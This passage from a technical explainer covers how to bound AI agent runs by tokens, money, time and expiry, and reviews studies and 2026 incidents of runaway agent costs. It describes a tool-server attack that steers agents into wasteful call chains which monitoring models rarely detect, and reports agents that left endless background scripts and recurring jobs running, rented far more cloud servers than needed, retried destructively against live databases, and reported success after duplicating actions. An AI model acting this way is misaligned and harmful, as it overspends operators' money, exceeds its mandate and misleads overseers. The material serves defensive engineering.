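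The number of tokens a run uses also depends on what the tools return and when. If the agent opens a web page of 20,000 tokens on the first step, the model reads it on each of the 19 later steps, which adds 380,000 tokens and almost doubles the total. The same page opened on step 19 adds only 20,000. Both runs take 20 steps, so a step limit can't distinguish them. Limiting the length of tool results helps, as does shortening the history when it gets too long. If the scaffold never sends more than *H* tokens per step, the model reads at most *nH* tokens in *n* steps, although replacing the old history with a summary may take another model call.

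### Caching

Caching lets a server reuse the calculations it saved for an earlier prompt when a new prompt begins with the same text. Many providers then charge less for the repeated tokens.

In the 20-step run, 40,000 of the 420,000 tokens are new and 380,000 are repeats. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the cost of reading falls from $1.26 to about $0.23. The 40-step run has 80,000 new tokens and 1,560,000 repeats, so its cost falls from $4.92 to about $0.71. Even at the lower price, doubling the number of steps triples the cost, and the ratio gets closer to four as runs get longer.

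An operator who wants a guaranteed maximum cost can't count on the discount. Providers delete saved calculations after a while, so a slow tool call can mean that the next model call is billed at full price for all its input. A change near the start of the history, such as an updated timestamp, has the same effect. Some providers also charge extra for saving text to the cache, which the maximum has to include.

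In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet used an average of 10,700 uncached input tokens per task, 18,200 tokens read from the cache, 4,900 written to it and 720 output tokens. A budget that counted only output tokens would have covered about 2% of the total. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so they made up a larger share of the bill, but most of the spending was still outside such a budget.

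### Charging before the call

Money is a natural unit for an agent's fuel counter because it puts every kind of token and every paid tool on one scale. But nobody knows the price of a model call until the model has finished its reply. Fang and colleagues' scaffold estimates the charge before each action and subtracts the true cost afterwards, so the last action can take the agent over its budget. In their experiments, they count any run that goes over budget as a failure.

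A loop that overspends still terminates at the next check, but the overspending can be expensive. If an agent has one cent left and its next call reads 80,000 tokens, that call costs 24 cents at the uncached price.

Ethereum's method of paying in advance avoids this. Before each call, the scaffold can count the tokens in the history, assume the reply will have the maximum length *L*, and set aside enough money for both. If too little is left, it doesn't make the call. After the call, it returns any unused money to the budget. Suppose the history has 40,000 tokens, *L* is 1,000, and input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15. The scaffold sets aside $0.12 for the input and $0.015 for the output. If the reply has only 200 tokens, the scaffold returns $0.012.

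With this method the agent can't exceed its budget if the prices are correct and the scaffold treats paid tools the same way. The termination proof holds despite the refund, because the refund is always smaller than the amount set aside, so the balance falls with every call. The proof would fail if the budget were refilled during the run.

The scaffold should also reserve enough tokens for a final answer. In this situation, Fang and colleagues' agent instructs the model to answer from the evidence it already has. The scaffold then has to accept whatever the model replies, as with a final call at a step limit.

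### A tool that runs up the bill

An agent can waste many tokens without exceeding a correct budget. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a tool server but can't change the agent, the model or the user's request. The attacker alters only the text that the server shows to the model, so that the model makes a long series of wordy tool calls before the server returns the correct result. The user usually still gets a correct answer, but the agent uses many more tokens to produce it.

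They tested six models in a simulated agent, on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase for any model on either benchmark was about 66-fold. The agents still completed most of their tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B on one benchmark, 96.2% of the attacked runs both made the intended long series of calls and succeeded, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%.

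These figures count only output tokens. The long requests also stay in the history, so the operator pays for the model to process them again on later steps. The attack used 100 to 560 times as much energy as normal runs and roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines.

The server limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, but this helped little because the model spread its output over several replies. Zhou and colleagues also tried asking the model to check its own behaviour and having other models judge the full record, but these methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The calls looked like normal tool use, and the final answers were right.

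Limits on total tokens and tool calls capped the damage, but the attack still succeeded within those limits for most of the models and tended to use up the budget. If a query normally takes 87 tokens and the budget is 20,000, an attacker can still multiply its output by about 230. An operator can reduce that multiple by giving simple tasks smaller budgets, at the risk of cutting off some that turn out to be hard.

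The attacker also pays almost nothing for this. On Ethereum, the sender of a slow transaction has to buy its gas, and Swende and Szilagyi estimated in 2021 that filling one block would cost about 1.5 ether. The owner of a malicious tool server only sends text, while the agent's operator pays for the tokens.

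## Timeouts, hanging calls and work that outlasts the loop

The termination proofs for step budgets and fuel counters hold only if every call to a model or tool returns, so a budget of 20 steps doesn't guarantee termination if the call in step 3 hangs. A timeout removes this condition because the scaffold stops waiting after a fixed time, even if the call hasn't returned.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs in four open-source agent projects that appear only after particular model outputs. In 33 of them, the agent kept repeating an unproductive action, which a step budget would eventually stop. A step budget would not help with the nine in which the agent hung, all of them in the command-line agents Codex and Gemini CLI. The study left out bugs that don't depend on the model's output, such as network failures,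 so hangs are probably more common in practice than in this sample.

### Ceasing to wait and ending the work

To enforce a timeout, a scaffold has the operating system wake it when the result arrives or when a set time, such as 120 seconds, has passed, whichever comes first. Checking the clock between steps isn't enough, because the scaffold never reaches the next step during a hanging call. The timer should use the system's monotonic clock, which only moves forward, because an agent with administrator rights could keep setting the ordinary clock back and postpone the deadline forever.

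The timer limits how long the scaffold waits. Whether the work also stops depends on where it is running.

If the tool runs as a function in a thread (a separate line of execution inside the scaffold's own process), the scaffold usually can't stop it. Python, for example, has no supported way to kill a thread from outside. The function keeps running alongside the loop and may write to a file several steps after the scaffold has recorded it as timed out. Python also normally waits for its threads to finish before exiting, so the program can hang even after the loop has returned an answer.

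The operating system can kill a separate process even if its code doesn't respond to a request to stop, but any processes it started may keep running. Chen and colleagues describe a case where a shell command in Codex started a child process and then timed out. Codex killed the main process, but the child kept running and held the output channels open. Codex kept waiting for the output to end, so the agent hung even though the timeout had fired.

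A scaffold can prevent this by killing the whole process group and setting a deadline for reading its output. But a model that may output anything can write a program that leaves the group. Running the tools in a container or virtual machine is safer because the scaffold can shut down everything inside at once.

With a remote service, the scaffold can only close the connection or send a request to cancel. The server may continue working after the connection closes. If the scaffold abandons a model call, the provider determines whether the model stops writing and whether the operator pays for the discarded reply.

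### How long 20 steps can take

If each step makes one model call with a 60-second timeout and one tool call with a 120-second timeout, 20 steps take at most 20 × 180 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour, plus the scaffold's own processing time.

This calculation is wrong if the client library, the code that sends requests to the model provider, silently retries failed calls. With two retries, a model call can take 3 × 60 = 180 seconds, so a step can take 300 seconds and the run 100 minutes. Pauses between retries add a little more.

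The OpenAI and Anthropic Python libraries both default to two retries and a ten-minute timeout. An operator who keeps these defaults allows three ten-minute attempts, or 30 minutes, per model call. With the same tool timeout as before, 20 steps can take 640 minutes, or more than ten and a half hours.

A single reply can also request 100 tool calls. If the scaffold runs them one after another, each step can take 12,060 seconds even without retries, so 20 steps can take 67 hours.

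A timeout on a network request may also limit only the wait for the next piece of data, not the request's total length. The read timeout works this way in HTTPX, the library from which both clients' networking code descends. A server that sends a few characters every nine minutes never triggers a ten-minute read timeout, so it can keep one call open indefinitely. A malicious tool server could do this.

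If the timeout is too short, every attempt can fail. Anthropic's *Python SDK* guide warns that if a reply sent in one piece takes longer than the timeout, the client drops the connection and retries without receiving anything. If a reply needs 90 seconds and the timeout is 60, three attempts take three minutes and produce nothing. The scaffold's fuel counter may record one call, or none, even though the provider has processed three.

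A single deadline for the whole run avoids most of this arithmetic. Before each call, the scaffold sets the timeout to the smaller of the call's own limit and the time left in the run, and counts retries as part of the call. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that ordinary infrastructure has worked this way for years. Kubernetes, which runs containers on clusters of machines, can end a job at a set time whatever its code is doing. The workflow system Temporal has a time limit that covers a task and all its retries.

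### A time ceiling with a reserve

A hard deadline can throw away finished work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes an agent running on Grok 4.6 that had ten minutes to find out the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN that the task didn't require, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent made 18 failed attempts to log in with it. During those attempts it also looked up the order and found its status, "Delivered", but the ten minutes ran out before it told the customer.

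Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine reserves time at the end of each loop for a handoff to the next run. Each loop declares a time ceiling *W* and a reserve *r*, which must be less than half of *W*. With a ceiling of 60 minutes and a reserve of five, no attempt can start or continue after minute 55. The agent can use the remaining time for one last turn to record what it has done and what is left, so the next run doesn't have to start over. If this turn hangs, the engine cuts it off at minute 60. If an operator uses the kill switch, the loop stops immediately with no handoff.

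The reserve comes out of the 60 minutes. If the engine instead granted an extra turn at minute 60, the real limit would be 60 minutes plus however long the agent took to write its summary.

The ceiling doesn't apply to the gate, because a check that stops halfway gives no verdict. The gate has its own timeout, *G*, and Bhardwaj and colleagues give *W* + *G* as the maximum length of the run, which is 70 minutes with a ten-minute gate timeout. Their proof supports a slightly lower maximum of 65 minutes, because the last gate must start by minute 55.

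A slow gate can also use up the reserve. If the last attempt ends at minute 54 and the gate takes ten minutes, it finishes at minute 64, and no time is left for the handoff. To guarantee a handoff, the reserve has to be longer than the gate's timeout.

In the released engine, the gate's timeout equals the ceiling, so the stated maximum is 2*W*. An operator who approves a 60-minute run may wait almost two hours for it to end. The ceiling also covers only one loop. If each node in the invoice graph had a 60-minute ceiling, a five-minute reserve and a ten-minute gate, and the nodes ran one at a time, three passes could take 9 × 65 = 585 minutes.

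### Limits that nothing enforced

In an earlier version of the engine, the time ceiling had almost no effect. All 69 loops in the authors' catalogue declared one. The engine validated the number, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards, but checked it against the elapsed time only before each attempt. One loop with a 120-second ceiling spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, and stopped only because another component had an unrelated default limit of 300 seconds.

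The tests hadn't caught this because their demonstration worker finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds. No test reached a ceiling, so all of them would have passed whether or not the ceilings were enforced.

Because the ceilings weren't enforced, it had also gone unnoticed that they were far too low. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by real agents and found a median of 48.3 seconds and a maximum of 270.6. By that median, at least half of the turns would have fitted into 60 seconds, though there usually wouldn't have been time for a second turn. They therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that no ceiling in the catalogue could have fitted even one real turn. They raised the ceilings to 90 seconds per permitted attempt plus the reserve, which gives a ten-attempt loop just over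 15 minutes.

The repair introduced another mismatch. The proof requires the reserve to be less than half of the ceiling, but the new code allowed it to be exactly half. A test of this case passed because its expected value came from the code rather than the proof.

Deleting the enforcement code to see which test fails also exposes limits like these. With the repaired time limit removed, a run with a two-second ceiling took 60.1 seconds. If developers set limits directly in code and leave out the time ceiling, the gate still gets no timeout, and a single hanging check can hang the run.

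### What an interrupted action leaves behind

When a tool call times out, the scaffold often can't determine what happened. Suppose the agent sent a payment service a request to charge a customer. The request may have been lost or may still be on its way, or the charge may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the request was for a batch of charges, the service may have completed only some of them.

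Checking the account before trying again often prevents a duplicate action. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services over 25,930 episodes. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of episodes.

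Li proves that no amount of checking fixes this unless the delay has a known maximum. A request that times out may have been lost, or it may take effect after a long delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, the agent sees the same thing in both cases: a timeout and no charge. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must send a new one at some point. It will do the same when the request is only delayed, and if the delay is long enough, the customer pays twice.

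A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out at most one request with each key, so a delayed original and its retry produce only one charge. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

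The scaffold should therefore attach the keys itself. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a model's choice of key can depend on how the keys are labelled. Given a valid key and an extra one, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key".

Silently retrying tool calls is more harmful than silently retrying model calls. In Li's experiments, adding silent retries to the tool client lowered the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The agent's final report is an unreliable sign of whether something went wrong, because agents that had duplicated an action still reported success 90% of the time.

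An operator can prevent duplicates and still not know what happened. In tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), idempotency with stable action identities prevented duplicates, but some outcomes stayed ambiguous unless the system later compared its records with the service's. The full set of safeguards reduced throughput to about a seventh of an unprotected system's. If the scaffold can't establish the outcome before its deadline, it should record the outcome as unknown, because the next run might repeat an action marked "failed".

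### Work that continues after the loop

An agent can finish well within its limits but leave behind work that has no limit. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases from a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a shell and could send email and chat messages.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash gave it a monitoring task. Ash wrote two shell scripts, a monitor and an updater, both of which were infinite loops. It started them and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

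The researcher also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

Limits on a single run would not have stopped this exchange. Each reply can be a short run that ends normally, but its last message starts a run of the other agent. The two agents form an outer loop, and neither scaffold counts how many times that loop repeats. At the prices used earlier, the 60,000 tokens cost less than a dollar, but only because the agents wrote little.

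Scheduled runs have the same effect by design. OpenClaw, the software behind these agents, starts an agent run every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. If each run can take up to 20 steps, the agent can take up to 960 steps a day for as long as the machine is on.

Shutting down the container or virtual machine at the end of a run stops background processes inside it, but not work elsewhere, such as a job on a remote scheduler or a rented cloud machine that keeps running up charges. The most reliable protection is to give such work an expiry time when the agent creates it, enforced by the service that runs it, so that the work ends even if the scaffold has crashed. To keep agents from replying to each other indefinitely, the scaffolds can attach a count of remaining replies to each message, which the models can't edit. The scaffolds lower the count with each reply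 and refuse to deliver a message once it reaches zero.

All this works only if the agent has no other way to start lasting work. An agent with a general shell and open internet access can create an account on a service the operator has never heard of and schedule a job there. To guarantee that nothing outlasts the run, the operator has to restrict what the agent can reach.

### Waiting for a person

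Bhardwaj and colleagues' termination theorem excludes runs that are waiting for a person's approval, because attempt limits and the time ceiling can end the scaffold's own work but can't make the person answer. The person may be asleep or may have left the company.

A timeout on the approval would end the wait, as it does in Graph Harness, but the scaffold would then decide in the person's place. Refusing is the safer default. If the scaffold approved unanswered requests, an agent could get any action approved by asking when nobody was available, such as at night.

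It's often reasonable to let the run wait. The scaffold can save its state and exit, so a paused run uses no computing time and makes no model calls. But circumstances may change before the answer comes. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the timing of an authorization and the expiry of idempotency keys among the things to check before an agent acts. If someone approves a payment a week late, the key from the first attempt may have expired, and sending the request again could charge the customer twice.

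## A search for unbounded loops in 6,549 agent repositories

A limit guarantees termination only if a developer has added it, and only for the loop it restricts. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues searched public code for agents that lack such a limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for "infinite agentic loops", paths through an agent's code that can keep calling models or tools, or keep enlarging the history, with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 such paths in 47 projects.

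The repositories contain about 33 million lines of Python. Each had at least one star on GitHub, used at least one of eight agent frameworks and contained a working application, not a tutorial or a framework. IAL-Scan reads the code without running it, so it can find loops that have not yet caused trouble.

### From code to cycles

A text search for `while True` would miss many agent loops. In LangGraph, a developer declares that the tool node leads back to the model node, and the framework runs the loop. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, the developer lists the participants and the framework passes messages among them. IAL-Scan translates both these declarations and ordinary loops into a common form.

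IAL-Scan then builds a graph. The nodes are controllers (the conditions that determine whether a loop repeats), calls to models and tools, updates that make the history grow, and the functions or workflows that contain them. The arrows show which nodes can lead to which others. IAL-Scan also records every exit and limit, but ignores them when it looks for cycles.

To find the cycles, IAL-Scan divides the graph into strongly connected components, groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. A run that leaves a component can never return to it, and the graph is finite, so an endless run must eventually stay inside one component. IAL-Scan keeps a component if the agent can reach it from an entry point and the component contains costly calls or a growing history. It drops loops that are usually harmless, such as those that read a file or fetch successive pages of results. Finally,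 it checks whether a limit covers the repeated path.

In the paper's main example, a function in the bisheng project calls a model from the company Moonshot in a loop. The loop continues while the model's status field is missing or equals `tool_calls`. When the model requests a web search, the function adds the request to the history and calls the model again. The graph therefore has a cycle through the loop condition, the model call and the history update.

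The function also has a bug. If the model requests any tool other than web search, a `break` statement exits only the inner loop over the tool requests. The outer loop then calls the model again with the same history, so it will probably get the same reply.

### Exits that the model controls

The bisheng loop ends when the model's status changes. IAL-Scan doesn't count this exit as a limit because the status comes from the model, and a model that may output anything may return `tool_calls` every time. IAL-Scan treats exits that depend on tool results, errors or the state of a remote service the same way.

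In 13 of the 17 frameworks surveyed in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a run normally ends on a signal from the model, which is not a limit under this rule. One of them, CAMEL, ends its loop when a message contains the text `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`.

Liu's lint tool for λ_A is more lenient than IAL-Scan. It reports a group conversation as unbounded only if the configuration has neither a cap on turns nor a test for a closing message. A conversation with such a test but no cap would pass Liu's rule, but IAL-Scan would report it because nothing forces the conversation to stop.

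### The 68 confirmed failures

The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. For ambiguous cases, IAL-Scan sent the relevant code to GPT-5.5, which could reject a candidate but not add one. This left 74 reports. Two authors independently reviewed each report, agreed on 94.6%, and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six, the path was covered by a limit that was hard to find, such as a counter outside the loop body or a framework default of three iterations.

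| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a cap on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

LangGraph accounted for 23 failures and AutoGen for 22, together about two-thirds of the total. Both frameworks may be more common among the repositories than others, so these counts don't show that they are riskier.

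### A planner that retries until its output parses

One of the confirmed failures is in LiteRAG, where a planner asks a model for a plan. In outline, its code is:

```
success = false
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = model(request for a plan)
        try to parse reply as a plan
        if parsing worked:
            success = true
    if the plan is rejected:
        success = false
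```

If the reply doesn't parse, the program discards the error and calls the model again. If the reply parses but the program rejects the plan, line 9 returns to the start. The planner therefore runs forever if every reply is either malformed or a plan that the program rejects.

A single counter, set before line 2 and lowered before every model call, bounds both loops. Limiting the inner loop to five attempts isn't enough if the count restarts each time the loop does, because every rejected plan then restores the attempts, as a repair does in a workflow graph.

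The same problem arises when the inner loop is a complete agent. Suppose a program has one agent write a report and a second model evaluate it, and repeats this until the evaluator approves. The writing agent may have a limit of ten steps, but that limit usually resets with each call, as it does in the Strands Agents library. If the evaluator never approves, the writer can take ten more steps in every round. IAL-Scan therefore reports the outer loop unless something also limits the number of rounds.

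To check for this, a developer can take a diagram of the program and delete every arrow that lowers a counter, as long as nothing in the run ever raises that counter again. If no cycle remains and every call returns, the run must end, because it can follow the deleted arrows only finitely many times and can't go round forever on the others. In the example with the evaluator, the writer's step counter doesn't qualify, because each new round resets it. The cycle therefore stays in the diagram until the developer adds a counter for rounds.

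### An assistant that asks again when the reply is empty

NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant` contains a loop that continues only when the model returns nothing useful:

```
while true:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply requests a tool or contains text:
        return reply
    append "Respond with a real output." to history
```

In the basic agent loop, an empty reply ends the run. Here the developers have sensibly stopped treating an empty reply as an answer, but they haven't limited how many times the assistant can call the model again. If the model keeps returning empty replies, the history grows by one message each time, and the operator pays for the model to process all of it again.

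The code probably comes from a tutorial. LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot* has the same loop with the same wording and no limit. A project on Hugging Face has another copy that adds the instruction twice after every empty reply. Hou and colleagues left tutorials out of their collection, so their count excludes the tutorial itself but can include applications that copied its loop.

In the tutorial, the loop runs inside a single LangGraph node, where the framework's limit can't stop it. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, nodes are ordinary functions, and the limit counts super-steps, which are rounds in which one or more nodes run. The loop stays within one super-step however often it calls the model. A limit on one loop can therefore fail to stop another loop nested inside or around it. The simplest fix is to allow three attempts and then return an error.

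A cycle through several nodes does use up super-steps, so LangGraph's default limit should eventually stop it. The default is now 10,007 super-steps, which allows 5,004 model calls if model and tool nodes alternate. Hou and colleagues list framework defaults among the limits that can cover a path, but they also describe using the links between nodes to find LangGraph failures. Some of the 23 LangGraph failures may therefore be loops that would stop, but only after thousands of paid calls.

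### Tests of the tool, and a coding agent for comparison

Hou and colleagues disabled parts of IAL-Scan one at a time and ran it again on the 264 projects with candidates. Without information about the frameworks, IAL-Scan found 910 candidates instead of 340 and reported 276 instead of 74. Without the requirement that a cycle reach agent actions, costly calls or a growing history, it found 1,453 candidates, and GPT-5.5 used almost ten times as many tokens to sort through them. Without GPT-5.5, IAL-Scan reported all 340 candidates, including the 68 failures.

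Disabling the check for limits added only 25 candidates, perhaps because an earlier filter had already removed loops with obvious limits. The number of known failures reported also fell from 68 to 60, even though the change lets more candidates through. That drop may be due to chance, because three runs of the complete tool produced identical candidates, but GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the known failures. The experiment is good evidence that the framework knowledge reduces false alarms, but weak evidence that any one part helps to find more failures.

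They also gave the same task to the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5, with a three-minute limit per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects, so it might have found more with a longer limit. A simpler method, which sent Python files to the model one at a time, found 23.

IAL-Scan's score of 68 out of 68 can't be fairly compared with the other two methods' scores, because the 68 are by definition the failures it found. The other methods also flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported. The authors reviewed all 239 and found seven more real failures. The rest were mostly harmless, such as examples, loops driven by a human user and workflows that had a limit.

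### How common missing limits are

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not an estimate of how many agents lack a limit. That would require the tool's *recall*, the share of real failures it finds, as well as its precision. The tool found 68 failures in the 264 projects and missed at least seven, so its recall is at most 68/75, or about 91%. It could be much lower, because nobody looked for missed failures in the other 6,285 repositories.

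GPT-5.5 may also have rejected some real failures. The second run produced 73 reports, of which 64 were known failures and at most six were known false alarms, so at least three were candidates that GPT-5.5 had rejected in the first run. By the same reasoning, the third run had at least four. The authors calculated precision from their review of the first run only.

The 68 failures are paths without a recognised limit, which the authors confirmed by reading the code, not by watching an agent run out of control. They list running up the bill for model calls as a consequence of 65 of the failures, but some of these loops might never do so because a limit outside the repository, such as a web server's timeout or a spending cap on the model account, would stop them first.

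The study also leaves out work that an agent wastes before reaching a limit, such as repeating the same failed search until its budget runs out, because the code alone can't show whether an agent will make progress.

### Checking only that an exit exists

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflow graphs for a weaker property. The tool extracts a graph from code written for any of four frameworks and runs six checks on it. One check looks for dead ends. Another works backwards from the exits and reports any node that a run can get to but that has no path to an exit.

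They tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written. In one, it detected a group of brainstorming agents that took turns with no path to an exit. Five of the 18 had structural defects, but this rate doesn't apply to real projects either, because typical mistakes were included on purpose.

The check runs all its structural tests on a graph with 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. But it would pass a graph of the basic agent loop, in which the model can always end the loop but nothing forces it to. It would also miss the loop in LangChain's tutorial, because it doesn't look inside nodes. Conversely, the tool would still report the brainstorming agents if a cap of 20 turns made them stop, because their graph would have no path to an exit.

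## Costly agent runs of 2026 and the limits they lacked

Hou and colleagues found missing limits by reading code, which can't show how much a missing limit would cost. Several operators learned the cost in 2026, when they received their bills.

### An accounting agent that kept retrying

A financial-services company's agent investigated anomalies in the ledger and could write directly to the billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

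The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) reported on it for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the details second-hand in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The figures are round, so anything calculated from them is an estimate.

These figures imply about $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second. A loop that waits for each reply could hardly run that fast. At two seconds per call, 15,000 calls would take over eight hours, so the agent was probably making many calls at once. Churchill describes the loop as recursive. If every failed attempt started two more, 14 levels would produce 16,383 calls, so a depth limit of 20 would not have stopped the run.

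The following table estimates what other limits would have allowed, assuming a steady 15,000 calls per hour at equal prices.

| Limit | Calls made | Time until the run stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls per record | 3 | About 1 second | $10 |
| 100 calls in total | 100 | 24 seconds | $333 |
| $1,000 in total | 300 | 72 seconds | $1,000 |
| Ten-minute timeout | 2,500 | 10 minutes | $8,333 |
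| One-hour timeout | 15,000 | 1 hour | $50,000 |

The limit per record looks best only because a single record was corrupted. If 5,000 records were corrupted, three calls for each would again add up to 15,000, so the company would also need a limit on total calls.

Churchill recommends setting a cumulative budget and a cap on the rate of calls, and halting the agent when it reaches either. The halt is essential because many rate limiters only make a program wait. If the cap is 200 calls per hour and the scaffold resumes when the next hour begins, the agent can continue forever, spending up to $667 an hour, or $16,000 a day.

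Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. An instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee this, so the scaffold has to count the errors. It should count all errors, not just consecutive ones, because a model could reset a consecutive count by making one harmless successful call after every second failure.

### A wallet that refilled itself

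Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for his coding agent from a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Jenkins looked at his phone over dinner and found that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000. Many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but he had no such limit.

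Jenkins directed the agent himself rather than leaving it to run unattended in a loop. He blames some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on conversations that drifted as he kept asking for more of something he turned out not to want.

The wallet would not have stopped an unattended loop either. Its balance falls with every call, like a fuel counter, but the refill raises it again before the loop has to stop. If the wallet starts with $1,000 and each call costs 50 cents, it is empty after 2,000 calls. The refill then restores the original balance and the agent can make another 2,000, so only the credit on the card decreases over the whole run.

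Capping the number of refills makes the wallet limit total spending, just as capping repairs lets a workflow graph restore its attempts safely. With a starting balance of $1,000 and at most *k* refills of $1,000, the agent can spend at most $1,000 × (*k* + 1). If Jenkins had switched off automatic refills, the session would have stopped when the balance first ran out, before the charge that annoyed him. Smaller refills alone wouldn't have limited the total, because a hundred refills of $10 cost as much as one of $1,000.

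A budget can also refill on a schedule, as many subscription allowances do. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user describes a session on 29 July 2026 that used up an entire usage window and produced nothing. The user counts 25,000 calls and suspects that the program kept restarting itself. The allowance limited the loss to one window. If a $50 allowance renews weekly, an agent stuck in a loop for a year can use about $2,600. The total has no maximum, because the loop could continue for another year, but the operator knows the most it can cost in any week. A wallet that refills whenever it is empty doesn't limit spending even within an hour.

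A separate spending limit could cap the refills if the company selling the tokens enforces it. Another Codex user's post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, reports 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, costing roughly $453. The account recharged automatically from the user's card three times. The user had set a spend limit of $600, but the bill for July came to $812.47. The limit didn't stop the spending, unless the bill included charges it didn't cover.

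### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent posted a request to join it, saying its user wanted an index of the network. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the perspective of the people who received the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

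According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an operator gave an agent full access to an account with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan a network at 20 gigabits per second. It then submitted the same deployment template repeatedly, duplicating the whole set. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

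Some of the cost may have come from people who noticed the agent and played with it. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic".

A step budget is a poor way to limit this kind of cost, because a server costs money for as long as it runs, even if the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 steps creates five servers at every step, each costing $2 an hour, and finishes within ten minutes. The 100 servers would then cost $200 an hour, or $4,800 a day, until somebody shut them down. A token budget would not prevent this either, because a request for five servers can be as short as a request to read a file.

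Without an expiry time, even one rental has no maximum cost, so the scaffold can't calculate how much money to reserve for it. If every server shuts down automatically after two hours, the scaffold can reserve 5 × $2 × 2 = $20 for each set. With a $50 budget, it would approve two sets and refuse the third.

The agent mentioned in its first message that its AWS key would expire the following week. The expiry would have prevented the agent from renting more servers with the key, but AWS doesn't shut down a server when the key that created it expires.

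Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends an account rule that blocks expensive server types. Such a rule would have stopped the agent's first attempt to rent the five large servers. But it doesn't limit how many cheaper servers the agent can rent, and 4,000 small servers at five cents an hour each also cost $200 an hour. The account therefore needs a cap on the number of servers running at once and a shutdown time for each.

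The accounting agent had access to live databases, so one bad write could disrupt customers' transactions even if the call that made it cost less than a cent. A smaller budget reduces the number of bad writes but doesn't prevent the first. Churchill's remedy is to let the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

### Why an alert is not a limit

An alert tells someone that spending has passed a threshold, but the spending continues until that person does something about it. Suppose an agent spends *r* dollars an hour, the alert threshold is *A* dollars, the alert arrives *d* hours after the agent passes it, and the person takes another *s* hours to stop the agent. The bill is then

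*A* + *r*(*d* + *s*).

The operator chooses *A*, but the other quantities largely determine the bill. If the person is asleep or on holiday, *s* may be very large, and nothing in the system limits it.

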